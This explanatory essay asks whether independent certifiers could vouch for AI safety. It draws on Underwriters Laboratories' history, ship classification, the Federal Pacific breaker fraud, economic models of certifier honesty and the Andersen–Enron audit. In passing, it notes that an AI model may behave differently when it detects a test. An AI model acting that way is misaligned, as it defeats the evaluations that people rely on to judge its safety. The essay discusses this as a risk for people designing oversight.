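# Can independent certifiers vouch for AI when neither AI companies nor governments are trusted?

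## What does a certifier do, and why is one wanted for AI?

A certifier is a body, separate from both the maker and the buyer, that gives written assurance that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Certifiers, most of them private, examine electrical goods, ships, factories and food, and shoppers and governments rely on their findings. In recent years lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed doing the same for AI. A private certifier would test an AI system, or examine the company that built it, and state publicly whether it meets a standard. The idea appeals largely because many people do not trust AI companies to judge their own products, and many do not trust governments to judge them fairly or competently.

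### How a toaster gets its mark

Several organizations play a part in checking a toaster, each with its own job. The first writes a standard, the set of requirements that others will test the product against. Standards are written by committees of people who work mostly for manufacturers, laboratories and public agencies. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body in Geneva, publishes a standard for toasters that includes limits on how hot the casing may get and how easily a finger can reach a live part.

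A laboratory then tests a few sample toasters. Technicians run them hot, measure temperatures and stray current, trigger the faults listed in the standard and record the results. The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment* defines testing as a way to help determine one or more characteristics of an object. Somebody still has to decide whether the measurements are good enough.

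The certifier decides whether the results satisfy the standard and, if they do, issues a certificate. It may be a separate firm or another department of the company that runs the laboratory. ISO publishes standards but does not certify firms, although firms often advertise themselves as "ISO certified". Outside certification bodies examine them.

A certificate usually comes with the right to print the certifier's mark on the product, such as the UL mark of Underwriters Laboratories on American appliances. The laboratory examines only a few samples, but the mark goes on every unit made. Certifiers therefore keep checking production after issuing the certificate, which is called surveillance. A standard listed in iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*, a catalogue of the documents that govern certification, treats surveillance as part of any scheme that uses a third party's mark.

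An accreditation body assesses the certifier. Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier is competent and impartial. People often confuse accreditation with certification, so *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, a guide from the large certifier DNV, explains that accreditation applies to the certification body and certification to its client.

A certificate covers only what its standard requires, so a toaster that meets every electrical requirement may still burn the bread.

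### Who checks, and what they check

The manufacturer tests the toaster in its own quality-control laboratory long before a certifier sees it. This is called first-party assessment. If a department store sends an inspector to the factory before placing a large order, that is second-party assessment. Makers and buyers may both carry out tests that contribute to a certificate, but only a third party can certify, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains. Marks do not always show who did the checking. The CE mark on a toaster sold in the European Union rests on the maker's own declaration that the product meets EU law, which does not require an outside examiner for toasters.

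Most of what the public knows about the safety of AI models also comes from the maker. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the leading companies test their models, sometimes with help from outside "red teams" who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then publish technical reports on the results. In January 2026, consumers, businesses and governments had to take the companies' word for these tests, and the companies did not have to follow any particular standard in running or reporting them. An outside red team that reports privately to the developer is a third party but not a certifier, so it does not change this much.

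A reader of a certificate should ask who did the checking and what they examined. The simplest case is a product test, in which the examiner runs the product and sees what it does. With an AI model, that can mean sending it thousands of requests and scoring the answers, or trying to find prompts that get past its safeguards.

An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in a report, which may lead to a certificate. Auditors often examine an organisation by reading records, interviewing staff and watching how the work gets done. A company that passes an audit against ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management, can obtain a certificate for its management system. According to Jeffries and Reda, such a certificate offers confidence that processes are in place, that staff perform them systematically and that the firm works to improve them. That confidence is useful,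 but it concerns how the organisation works. A factory can follow its certified procedures exactly and still make thousands of toasters with the same design flaw. Likewise, an AI developer could hold a certificate for its risk management and still release a dangerous model.

An examiner may also verify a single claim, such as a toaster maker's claim that a toaster uses a fifth less electricity than the previous model. An AI developer might claim that it finished a certain set of tests before release, or kept a certain kind of material out of the training data. The international vocabulary reproduced by NIST, the US standards agency, lists verification separately from testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. Verifying a claim can be cheap and conclusive, but it doesn't show whether the claim was the right one to verify.

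Proposals for AI draw on all of these. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, finds that industry appeals, recent state laws, federal bills and executive action share the aim of a more formal process in which outsiders assess AI. Some proposals call for audits of particular uses, others for a single testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, or outside assessors who work inside the AI companies. Another model relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers.

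Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model for two years, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government defines which outcomes count as safe, licensed private bodies compete to check whether a system achieves them, and AI companies may volunteer to be checked in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity". The government would do the jobs that the standards committee and the accreditation body do for toasters. Fathom stresses that the builder, tester and standard-setter would be three separate bodies. The Center for Democracy and Technology is warier, and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

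### Why buyers cannot judge AI safety for themselves

Certifiers have a business largely because buyers cannot see for themselves whether a product is safe. A shopper can judge a toaster's colour in the shop and its browning after a week of breakfasts. But ten years without a fire would not show that its insulation is sound, because most owners of a slightly dangerous toaster would not have a fire either. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973. Repairs are the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

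Someone who uses a chatbot at work soon learns whether it writes well or gets sums wrong, but learns almost nothing about whether the model would help a stranger plan an attack, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether the developer quietly dropped an evaluation that had gone badly. Such failures may be rare, and much of the harm may fall on people who never used the product. The developer also has the best evidence about them. A large customer such as a bank can test a model for its own needs before signing a contract, but it has little reason to pay for a search for dangers to everyone else.

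Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a nonprofit to promote outside audits of AI companies, compares AI to household goods. He told Kahn that someone who buys a vacuum cleaner can rely on independent laboratories having tested parts such as the battery against strict safety standards. The comparison helps explain why people want AI certifiers, but it is a weaker guide to whether they will succeed, because engineers have long known how batteries catch fire and AI failures are less well understood.

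### Whom people trust to judge AI

Many Americans distrust both the government and companies on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively (41% answered "not too much" and 26% "none"). For US companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly, the total was 59% (38% "not too much" and 21% "none"). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure for companies has not changed since 2024, while the figure for the government has risen from 62%.

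That small rise combines two large shifts in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that among Democrats and people who lean that way, the share with little or no confidence in the government as a regulator of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Some of this distrust is therefore probably about who holds office, and each party's trust in a public testing agency might also rise and fall with elections. People can distrust the regulator and still want more regulation. In a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

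The premise that people don't trust governments on AI is weaker outside the United States. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that on average 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%. Small differences in wording also change these numbers. In a separate Pew survey that spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively.

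Most surveys that include independent experts as an option find more support for them than for companies or the government. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey that asked US adults who should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts drew 72%, the government 48% and each company 37%. The shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a survey of 1,690 US adults in June 2026, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a US poll from spring 2026 in which 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected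 officials. Fathom has an interest in that result, but Gallup's figure for experts is almost the same.

The largest survey is less encouraging for would-be certifiers. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents were asked whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party scored lowest, though 74% agreed that it would (University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). The other seven, including monitoring for accuracy and a right to keep one's data out of the system, scored between 82% and 86%. KPMG helped pay for the study and sells assurance services, so this finding at least does not favour the sponsor's business.

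In most of these polls, people trust governments more than companies to judge whether AI is safe, but trust companies more to use it. Governments lead in Gallup's question about testing. Verasight found that 30% trusted the US government more to determine whether a particular model was safe, against 14% for its developer, Anthropic. In the advanced economies surveyed by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 64% of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and 58% had it in their government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of minus 14 among Americans for using AI responsibly, and the federal government a lower one. Fathom's poll is an exception because companies rank ahead of federal agencies even for governing AI.

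These polls measure support for the general idea of "independent experts", since none of them named a specific body or said who would fund it or how it would be chosen. Opinion may also be less settled than the headline figures suggest. Verasight's result of 89% in favour and 11% against has no undecided category, whereas 56% said they did not know enough to have a view on the question about Anthropic's model, which gave them that option. A real tester will have funders, colleagues and probably known political opinions. The 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, according to ASIS International's summary, found 70% of people unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, facts, ways of solving problems or background differed from their own. Some of Gallup's 72% might therefore change their minds once they knew who the expert was.

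Even if every respondent had thought hard about the matter, their preference for independent testers would not be evidence that any actual tester is reliable. Certification is itself a credence good, because the public cannot watch the testing laboratory at work or tell a careless certificate from a careful one. Using a certifier therefore moves the problem of trust from the AI company to the certifier.

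### Four tests for a certifier

Outsiders can examine the certifier's income, ties, liabilities and skills, and use each to test whether the certifier deserves to be believed.

Independence of funding depends on who pays the examiner and who picks it. The toaster maker normally picks and pays the examiner, an arrangement known as client-pays, so a maker who dislikes strict laboratories can look for a more lenient one. An examiner is independent in this sense if it can fail a client without endangering its own income.

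A certifier is captured when it comes to serve an interest it was meant to check. Besides fees, the causes can include staff who hope for jobs at the companies they assess, company seats on the committee that writes the standard, and dependence on a company's goodwill for access. Governments and political movements can capture a certifier too.

A certifier should also face consequences for its mistakes, because otherwise careful work only adds to its expenses. If it approves a toaster that burns down a house, it may lose a lawsuit, its accreditation or its customers.

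The last test is technical competence, meaning whether the examiner could find a fault and whether the standard requires anyone to look for it. An honest examiner without this competence can still miss the fault. A laboratory that tests toasters can hire from a large pool of electrical engineers, but few people have the mix of technical and governance knowledge needed to audit AI. Kahn notes that those few often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

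## How did private testing laboratories come to be trusted?

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American certifier, began in 1894 as a workshop for fire insurers, also called underwriters. Electric wiring was spreading through cities full of wooden buildings, and the insurers had little experience to help them price the risk. They paid an engineer to find out which equipment would start fires, rather than wait to learn it from claims.

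### Insurers pay for the first tests

William Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then inspected wiring for an association of fire insurers in Boston. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's authorised history, he urged his employer to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association turned him down.

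Merrill got a second chance in Chicago. For the World's Fair of 1893, builders ran miles of new wiring close to façades of jute and plaster, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They sent for Merrill, and partly because of his inspections, they agreed to provide coverage. Manufacturers he had met at the fair began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. Insurers and some of these manufacturers then backed a laboratory, which he opened above a fire-patrol station. Its furniture and instruments cost $350, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a separate history of the company.

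Merrill's first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof, but he found that it absorbed moisture and was not an insulator, and he failed it. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

Merrill had good reason to be strict. The insurers who paid him would also have to pay for any fire caused by a bad switch he passed, while the cost of failing a good switch fell mainly on its maker. Insurers' money might have made the laboratory unfair to manufacturers, but it is hard to see how it could have made the laboratory lenient.

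### Manufacturers take over the bill

In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, and came to rely on the fees it charged manufacturers. Merrill wanted the separation because critics suspected the laboratory of serving the insurers. He feared that a hostile firm would sue or that an antitrust case would ruin UL's reputation. He also asked the Board to change the wording on UL's letterhead from "under the direction of" the Board to "established by" it. The separation addressed the suspicion about insurers but raised a new one, because UL now depended on the companies whose products it judged.

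Several things kept that dependence in check. A manufacturer paid whether the product passed or failed, and about half of all products failed, both in 1916 and over UL's first fifty years. UL refused to act as a consultant on products that had failed. It also had so little competition that a manufacturer who disliked a result had no comparable laboratory to turn to.

Insurers also kept control of UL. When UL went to court to claim tax exemption as a charity, the judges noted that all but two of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. They rejected the claim in 1943 because they saw UL's work as "science for the sake of business". The insurers' control helps explain why UL's mark deserved to be trusted. Although manufacturers paid the fees, most of the trustees worked for companies that would lose money if UL passed a dangerous product.

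In 1968 UL opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies and others, and limited any single interest to a third of the trustees. This made it harder for one group to control UL, but it also reduced the say of the insurers, which paid for fire losses.

### The label and the factory visit

The Iroquois Theatre fire, which killed 602 people in Chicago in 1903, showed the harm that careless or dishonest manufacturing could do. In UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill describes the theatre's fire extinguisher, which its maker had sold for $3, as a tin tube holding ten cents' worth of baking soda. Partly in response to the fire, UL started its label service in 1906.

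An inspector checked the first batch of a labelled product step by step, using a handbook written for that product, and then came back regularly. Inspectors tested every length of fire hose, because a failure could let a fire destroy a whole street. The number of labels rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. By the 1970s UL did not announce its visits, which made it harder for a factory to prepare an especially careful batch. Its inspectors made 254,000 visits in 1977.

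Factory inspectors still see only the goods at the factory. In 1935 UL sent out two mobile laboratories to test goods held by dealers and clients, as a "countercheck" on its factory work. Buying samples anonymously in shops is a stronger check, because the maker can't influence which unit the laboratory receives.

Buyers could sometimes check for themselves. Underwriters Laboratories tells of a town of 30,000 where officials tested their new UL-labelled fire hose and it burst at low pressure. A UL agent noticed scorched threads around the break and asked the fire chief to repeat the test. The hose lay across a fence topped with rough timber, and it began to smoke wherever it rubbed against the wood. UL preserved the story because it flatters UL, but it also shows that the two sides could easily settle the dispute by repeating the test and watching.

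### Who demanded the mark

UL had no legal power to make anyone use its services, as one of its officials told a group of political scientists in 1928. But insurers, code writers and governments gave manufacturers reasons to use them. UL sent its lists of approved goods to insurers, and property owners who used those goods could hope for lower premiums. The National Fire Protection Association, which wrote the National Electrical Code, built UL's findings into its codes and standards, and cities and states drew on these for their own rules. Within a few years of 1923, Portland and Los Angeles went further and required a UL listing for every electrical product sold there.

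Retailers also cared about product safety, since customers would blame the shop as well as the factory. Sears, long the country's largest department store chain, sold thousands of UL-certified products. John Drengenberg, a UL engineer, remembered testing a radio whose casing cracked on impact and exposed a live part. The maker strengthened the casing, and months later he found the new version in a Sears store. In 2003 the hardware chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier.

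A manufacturer who wanted to sell a product without UL's mark therefore had to persuade the insurer, the city inspector and the shop to accept it. Each had a separate reason to ask for the mark, and none had to understand the engineering behind it.

### A nonprofit with shareholders

UL lost its near-monopoly after OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, began recognising other laboratories in the late 1980s. Rivals could now test products against UL's standards. UL hired sales staff, bought foreign laboratories and promised manufacturers faster service. In 2012 it moved testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. The nonprofit parent owned all the shares and continued to develop standards.

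The nonprofit began selling those shares to the public in April 2024. UL Solutions (2024) announced an offering of 33.8 million shares at $28 each, all sold by the nonprofit, so the company raised no money. The nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement (2024), received $1.03 billion after costs for 19.4% of its stake and said it would spend the money on standards, public advocacy and safety research. By September the share price had risen 93%, and the nonprofit put another 20 million shares up for sale, according to Bloomberg's *UL Backer to Sell 20 Million Shares After Stock Nearly Doubles* (2024). That sale would leave it with about 70% of the company.

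UL Solutions' majority owner, a nonprofit with a safety mission, can protect managers who turn away profitable but doubtful work. But the nonprofit's wealth now rises and falls with the company's share price. It also develops standards that UL Solutions tests against, so a new requirement may improve both safety and sales. Insurers in the 1930s paid when a house burned down, whereas outside shareholders lose only if the public stops trusting the mark, which could take years.

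None of this is evidence that UL has relaxed its tests.

### Shipowners who change their examiner

Shipping went through a similar change. Classification societies set technical rules for the design, construction and condition of ships, and survey ships for compliance. Maritime Page's *Ship Classification Society* traces the practice to London coffee houses of the 17th and 18th centuries, where merchants and underwriters exchanged news about the condition of ships. Lloyd's Register is named after Edward Lloyd, who owned one of these coffee houses. Other countries founded their own societies in the 19th century, including those in Genoa in 1861, New York in 1862 and Oslo in 1864, according to IMarEST (2024), an institute for marine engineers.

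The early lists served people who had to insure or load a ship they could not inspect. Today the shipowner chooses the classification society and pays it. An owner can still hardly insure, finance or charter a ship without a class certificate, but insurers no longer choose who examines the ship.

Shipowners can choose from more than 50 organisations that offer some form of classification, according to *Classification What Why How* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. If a surveyor tells an owner to replace corroded steel, which means an expensive stay in a shipyard, the owner may look for a society that will not insist on it. The industry calls this "class hopping". According to a University of Greenwich blog, owners of substandard ships tend to avoid the high-quality societies,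 and this choice often affects the type or cost of their insurance.

Part of the solution was to make the societies' rules more alike, so that shipowners would gain less by switching between them. In 1930 an international convention on ship loading recommended that the societies work towards uniform standards of strength. Bunkerist's *Ship Classification Society* describes a later agreement, which it dates to 2009, that no IACS member would accept a ship until the owner had made the improvements the previous society had demanded.

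When a ship changes societies under the agreement, the new society obtains the ship's survey status, any outstanding conditions and its history from the old one, according to *Transfer of Class* by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), which calls the two the "gaining" and "losing" societies, covers most seagoing vessels of more than 100 gross tons. An owner can no longer escape the record of a known defect by changing societies within the association.

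But the owner may still choose a society whose surveyors are likely to find fewer defects next time, or leave for one outside IACS. IACS members also still compete for each other's ships. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of Class* offers owners a "hassle-free" move, and ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* promises one "at a minimal cost". These offers are not improper, but they are aimed at the shipowner, not the insurer. UL's clients had no such choice for most of the 20th century, so UL had little need for an agreement to stop them from switching.

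### The Federal Pacific breakers

UL's methods failed badly in the case of Federal Pacific Electric, an American manufacturer of circuit breakers. A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit is overloaded. A defective breaker may show no sign of the fault for years, because the fault only matters during an overload. The laboratory test is simple. A technician sends a set amount of excess current through the breaker and times how long it takes to trip.

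Federal Pacific sold its "Stab-Lok" breakers with the UL mark. *Shockingly Big Risk* (2020), a warning to owners of older buildings, says that the breakers were installed in a significant number of apartment blocks and commercial buildings built between 1960 and 1985. Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a set of excerpts from public documents, records that in June 1980 Reliance sued the seller for $345 million or cancellation of the purchase, alleging that Federal Pacific had for years used deceptive practices to obtain its UL listings.

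That same month Reliance told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. Reliance Electric (1980) announced in a press release that it was investigating a possible defect in the two-pole, 220-volt models, and it stopped shipping Stab-Lok equipment at about the same time. Nobody recalled the stock that supply houses already held. A year later Maritime Reporter (1981) published a notice that building owners should replace or modify several other Federal Pacific models, some of which were inside boxes made by other companies.

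According to CPSC (1983), the agency's own testing confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests, which check when a breaker trips. But the agency closed its investigation after two years because its data did not establish a serious risk of injury. This left open whether the breakers were safe, because the agency could not show how much harm they did, which is difficult when a fire may destroy the evidence.

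The question of fraud took much longer to settle. According to InspectAPedia (2007), a building-inspection website, the court in a New Jersey class action found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud by claiming that its breakers met the UL standard. The finding, published in 2005, indicates that the company cheated on the tests it needed both to get its UL listings and to keep them. The company also put UL labels on breakers that could not have passed the tests.

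UL's test was good, as the breakers' failure in the CPSC's testing shows, but Federal Pacific could interfere with how its products were tested. Repeated factory visits are of limited use if the client can choose the samples, arrange the test or falsify the records. UL could have guarded against this by buying breakers from ordinary dealers and testing them on its own equipment. Instead, a new owner exposed the fraud, having inside access to the company and $345 million to gain by doing so. Few certifiers have that kind of access or financial incentive.

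### Which of UL's conditions hold for AI

UL earned trust under favourable conditions, the most basic being that its tests were repeatable. Anyone with the right equipment could overload the same model of breaker and expect the same result. An AI tester can come close to this on a narrow question, such as how often a fixed version of a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to a fixed set of requests. But the result is a weaker guide to how the model behaves in everyday use. The developer may change the model or its safeguards a week later, users will make requests the tester never thought of, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer could also copy Federal Pacific's trick by giving the tester a more careful version of the model than the one it sells.

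UL also dealt with failures that people could see. Fires left visible damage and insurance claims, and UL collected accident reports and printed them in its journal. It did much worse where harm was slow or hidden. Its fire tests helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but they could not detect what the fibres did to people's lungs. Some AI failures are as visible as a fire, such as when a system deletes a customer's files. Others are hidden, as the harm from asbestos was, and a person whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a loan may never find out why. The catastrophes that worry many researchers most would need to be prevented before there were any accidents to learn from.

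The insurers who first paid for UL's tests, and who governed it for decades afterwards, bore the losses when a product failed. AI mostly lacks this arrangement. If developers hired and paid their own certifiers, much of the damage from a dangerous model could still fall on strangers. Insurers could again fund and govern testing if they covered such damage on a large scale and had enough experience to price it.

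Finally, UL could lose almost any client without much harm, because by the early 1940s about 5,000 manufacturers were making goods under its label. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so a certifier that specialised in them might lose a large part of its income by refusing to certify a single client's model. Far more companies build products on these models, such as tools for sorting job applications or answering customers' questions. A certifier of such products could have many clients and a narrower set of uses to test, which would put it much closer to Merrill's position.

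## When does a certifier's reputation keep it honest?

People who defend the client-pays arrangement often argue that a certifier has too much to lose by lying. Clients pay for its certificate because buyers believe it, so they would soon stop paying a certifier caught passing unfit products. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, makes this argument about auditors in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do high consulting fees compromise the independence of CPA firms*. He thinks partners would hardly ever agree to something improper for a large fee, because they value their firm's name too highly.

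Reputation keeps some certifiers honest but not others, depending on how much the certifier expects to earn in the future, how much it gains by passing an unfit client, and how likely others are to find out.

### What a certifier stands to lose

Suppose an honest certifier makes a profit of π each year. Money due next year is worth less than money today, so economists multiply it by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a dollar due in one year is worth 90 cents now and a dollar due in two years 81 cents. All profits from next year onwards are then worth δπ/(1−δ) today. A certifier that passes an unfit client gains g now, but runs a chance p that the truth comes out and ends its business. Honesty pays when

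g ≤ p × δπ/(1−δ)

If π = 10 and δ = 0.9, the certifier's future profits are worth 90. When p is 0.2, cheating costs the certifier 18 on average, so it stays honest unless it would gain more than that by cheating. When p is 0.02, the threshold falls to 1.8, less than a fifth of one year's profit.

A client can pressure a certifier to cheat by threatening to leave, even without offering a bribe. Suppose one client brings in 2 of the 10 the certifier earns each year and will go elsewhere if denied certification. If the certifier fails the client, it keeps 8 a year, which has a present value of 80, counting this year. If it cheats and passes the client, it earns 10 this year and has a four-in-five chance of keeping a future worth 90, for an expected total of 82. A certifier that cares only about money therefore passes the client.

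Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the truth took another ten years to come out, the profits at stake would be worth about 31 today, and at p = 0.2 the certifier would turn down only gains below about 6.

This calculation doesn't include the size of the harm. Unless the law makes it pay more, the most a certifier can lose is its business, even if a product it approved starts a fire that destroys a city.

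### Why frontier AI is a hard case

If a client provides a share s of the certifier's profit, the condition simplifies to s ≤ pδ, and the certifier's size doesn't matter. With δ = 0.9, a chance of exposure of about 1.1% is enough to keep a certifier with 100 equal clients honest, but the chance has to be at least 22% if there are only five. If UL's 5,000 or so manufacturers in the early 1940s had all been the same size, a chance of one in 4,500 would have been enough. A certifier that specialised in frontier models would be close to the five-client case.

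The chance of exposure, p, is also likely to be low. A certifier is exposed only if an unfit model does visible harm and somebody traces the harm to a fault the certifier should have found. Suppose, for illustration, that one unfit model in ten did visible harm and investigators traced half of those cases back to the certifier. Then p would be 0.05, but a certifier with five equal clients would need a p more than four times that for its reputation to keep it honest. For catastrophes, which are rarer, p would be lower still, and a careless certifier could keep a clean record for years.

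The truth can come out without a disaster. Staff can leak documents, and outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale. If a certifier states that a model refuses a certain kind of request, anyone with access can check by making such a request. Reputation therefore protects the public better when a certifier makes narrow claims that others can check than when it declares a model safe in general.

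### Honest certificates that carry little information

A certifier can be honest and still tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that learns what sellers know about their goods and chooses how much of it to tell buyers. In some markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

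For example, suppose sellers have goods worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers cannot tell them apart. The certifier charges just under $50 and gives every applicant the same certificate. Buyers assume that a seller without one has the worst goods and offer nothing, so almost every seller applies. Buyers then pay $50, the average value, for certified goods. They would have paid the same without the certifier, but now the certifier takes nearly all of the money. Celik and Strausz (2026) restate this result in *Informative Certification* and note that this kind of certification creates no value.

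Lizzeri's result requires a single certifier that charges a flat fee. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that could charge more for better certificates would earn the same profit while revealing everything. But such fees would give the certifier a reason to give clients better grades than they deserve.

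Lizzeri also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own goods, which fits AI badly because developers often do not know what their models can do. Celik and Strausz let sellers be partly ignorant. Their monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they already know by offering a menu of certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller picks. But it does less new testing than it could, and sometimes none, even though tests cost nothing in the model. If it offered weak sellers an informative test, strong sellers would want that cheaper contract too, and the certifier would have to cut its prices to stop them from switching. With AI, the public most needs new test evidence. A standard that specifies which tests a certifier must run and publish would leave it less freedom to test too little.

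### Why honesty may need high fees

*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificates carry no information. Informative certificates do create a reason for bribery, and Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when a certifier will turn the bribes down.

In the model, a series of producers each bring one good to market, worth between 0 and 1. The certifier charges a fee f and spends c on an honest test. Buyers learn the true value after they buy, and if the certificate was false they never trust the certifier again. When the certifier is honest, only producers with goods worth more than 2f find the fee worth paying. The remaining goods are worth f on average, so an uncertified good sells for f. A false top grade would raise the price to 1, which makes 1 − f the largest bribe a weak producer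 would pay. Bribes may come in clumsy forms, such as contracts for other services, so Strausz assumes that the certifier values them at only a fraction λ of what they cost the producer. The certifier stays honest when

λ(1−f) ≤ δ(1−2f)(f−c)/(1−δ)

This is the earlier condition in the case where exposure is certain. The left side is the gain from cheating, and (1−2f)(f−c) is the average profit per period from honest work.

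Raising a low fee encourages honesty because it gives the certifier more profit to protect and shrinks the largest bribe. If testing is free and bribes keep their full value, a fee of 0.05 keeps the certifier honest only if δ is at least 0.955. The fee a monopolist would choose, 0.25, lowers that minimum to 0.857. Surprisingly, Strausz finds that an even higher fee protects honesty best, although in this example it lowers the minimum only to 0.854.

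Strausz also finds that honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier does all the work. If two certifiers split the work, each has half as much future profit to lose, but a single client can still offer the same bribe. In the first example, π would fall to 5 and the certifier would resist gains only up to 9 instead of 18. This conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can make certifiers reveal more. Fathom's plan for AI, in which licensed private bodies compete, might make certificates more informative but also give the bodies less reason to refuse a bribe.

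Strausz's assumptions make it easier for the certifier to stay honest. Buyers always discover a false certificate, and in the main model each producer seeks certification only once, so the certifier has no regular clients to lose. Neither assumption would hold for a body that certified frontier AI models.

### Reputations built up and then spent

Buyers in Strausz's model trust the certifier completely or not at all. In practice trust builds up over time, and a certifier can choose when to exploit it. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this possibility for credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that borrowers will not repay.

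*Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes a model in which investors do not know whether a rating agency is committed to the truth or opportunistic, meaning honest only while honesty is profitable. The agency earns a fee only for a high rating, because projects with low ratings do not go ahead, and the fee rises with its reputation. An agency with an excellent reputation therefore earns the most from a false rating and has little more trust to gain from an honest one. If rating complex products is a major source of its income, an opportunistic agency inflates some ratings, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates them every time. Reputation keeps such an agency honest only when enough of its income comes from other sources.

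A long honest record may therefore be weaker evidence that the next certificate is honest than it seems. UL's practice of charging whether a product passed or failed would remove the most direct temptation to cheat in this model, though a certifier might still fear losing the client. The result is also a reason to prefer certifiers for whom AI is a sideline. A firm that mostly certifies boilers and batteries would risk all of that business by cheating on an AI model, although a specialist might run better tests.

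In one of Jeon and Lovo's models, a patient monopolist can build a reputation by rating truthfully, but a newcomer that must establish a reputation by a deadline cannot be believed. They also describe a model by Mariano in which a rating agency doubts its own information. If the public already holds a strong view, the agency repeats that view and ignores what it found. A new AI certifier could have both problems if its investors are impatient and its tests are immature.

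### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy trading company, until Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States*, gives the prosecution's account. Andersen billed Enron about $58 million in 2000 and had more than 100 accountants on the job. It classed Enron as high-risk but removed a senior accountant when Enron disagreed with him. It also let Enron lump together four off-the-books entities, which hid losses at some of them, although Andersen's own experts considered this a "black and white" violation of accounting rules.

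At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's leaders considered dropping Enron as a client. They estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable, according to Fox News (2015). According to an email about the meeting, reported by CNN Money (2002), executives called some of Enron's earnings "intelligent gambling". Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, said everyone involved had understood the risk and decided to go ahead.

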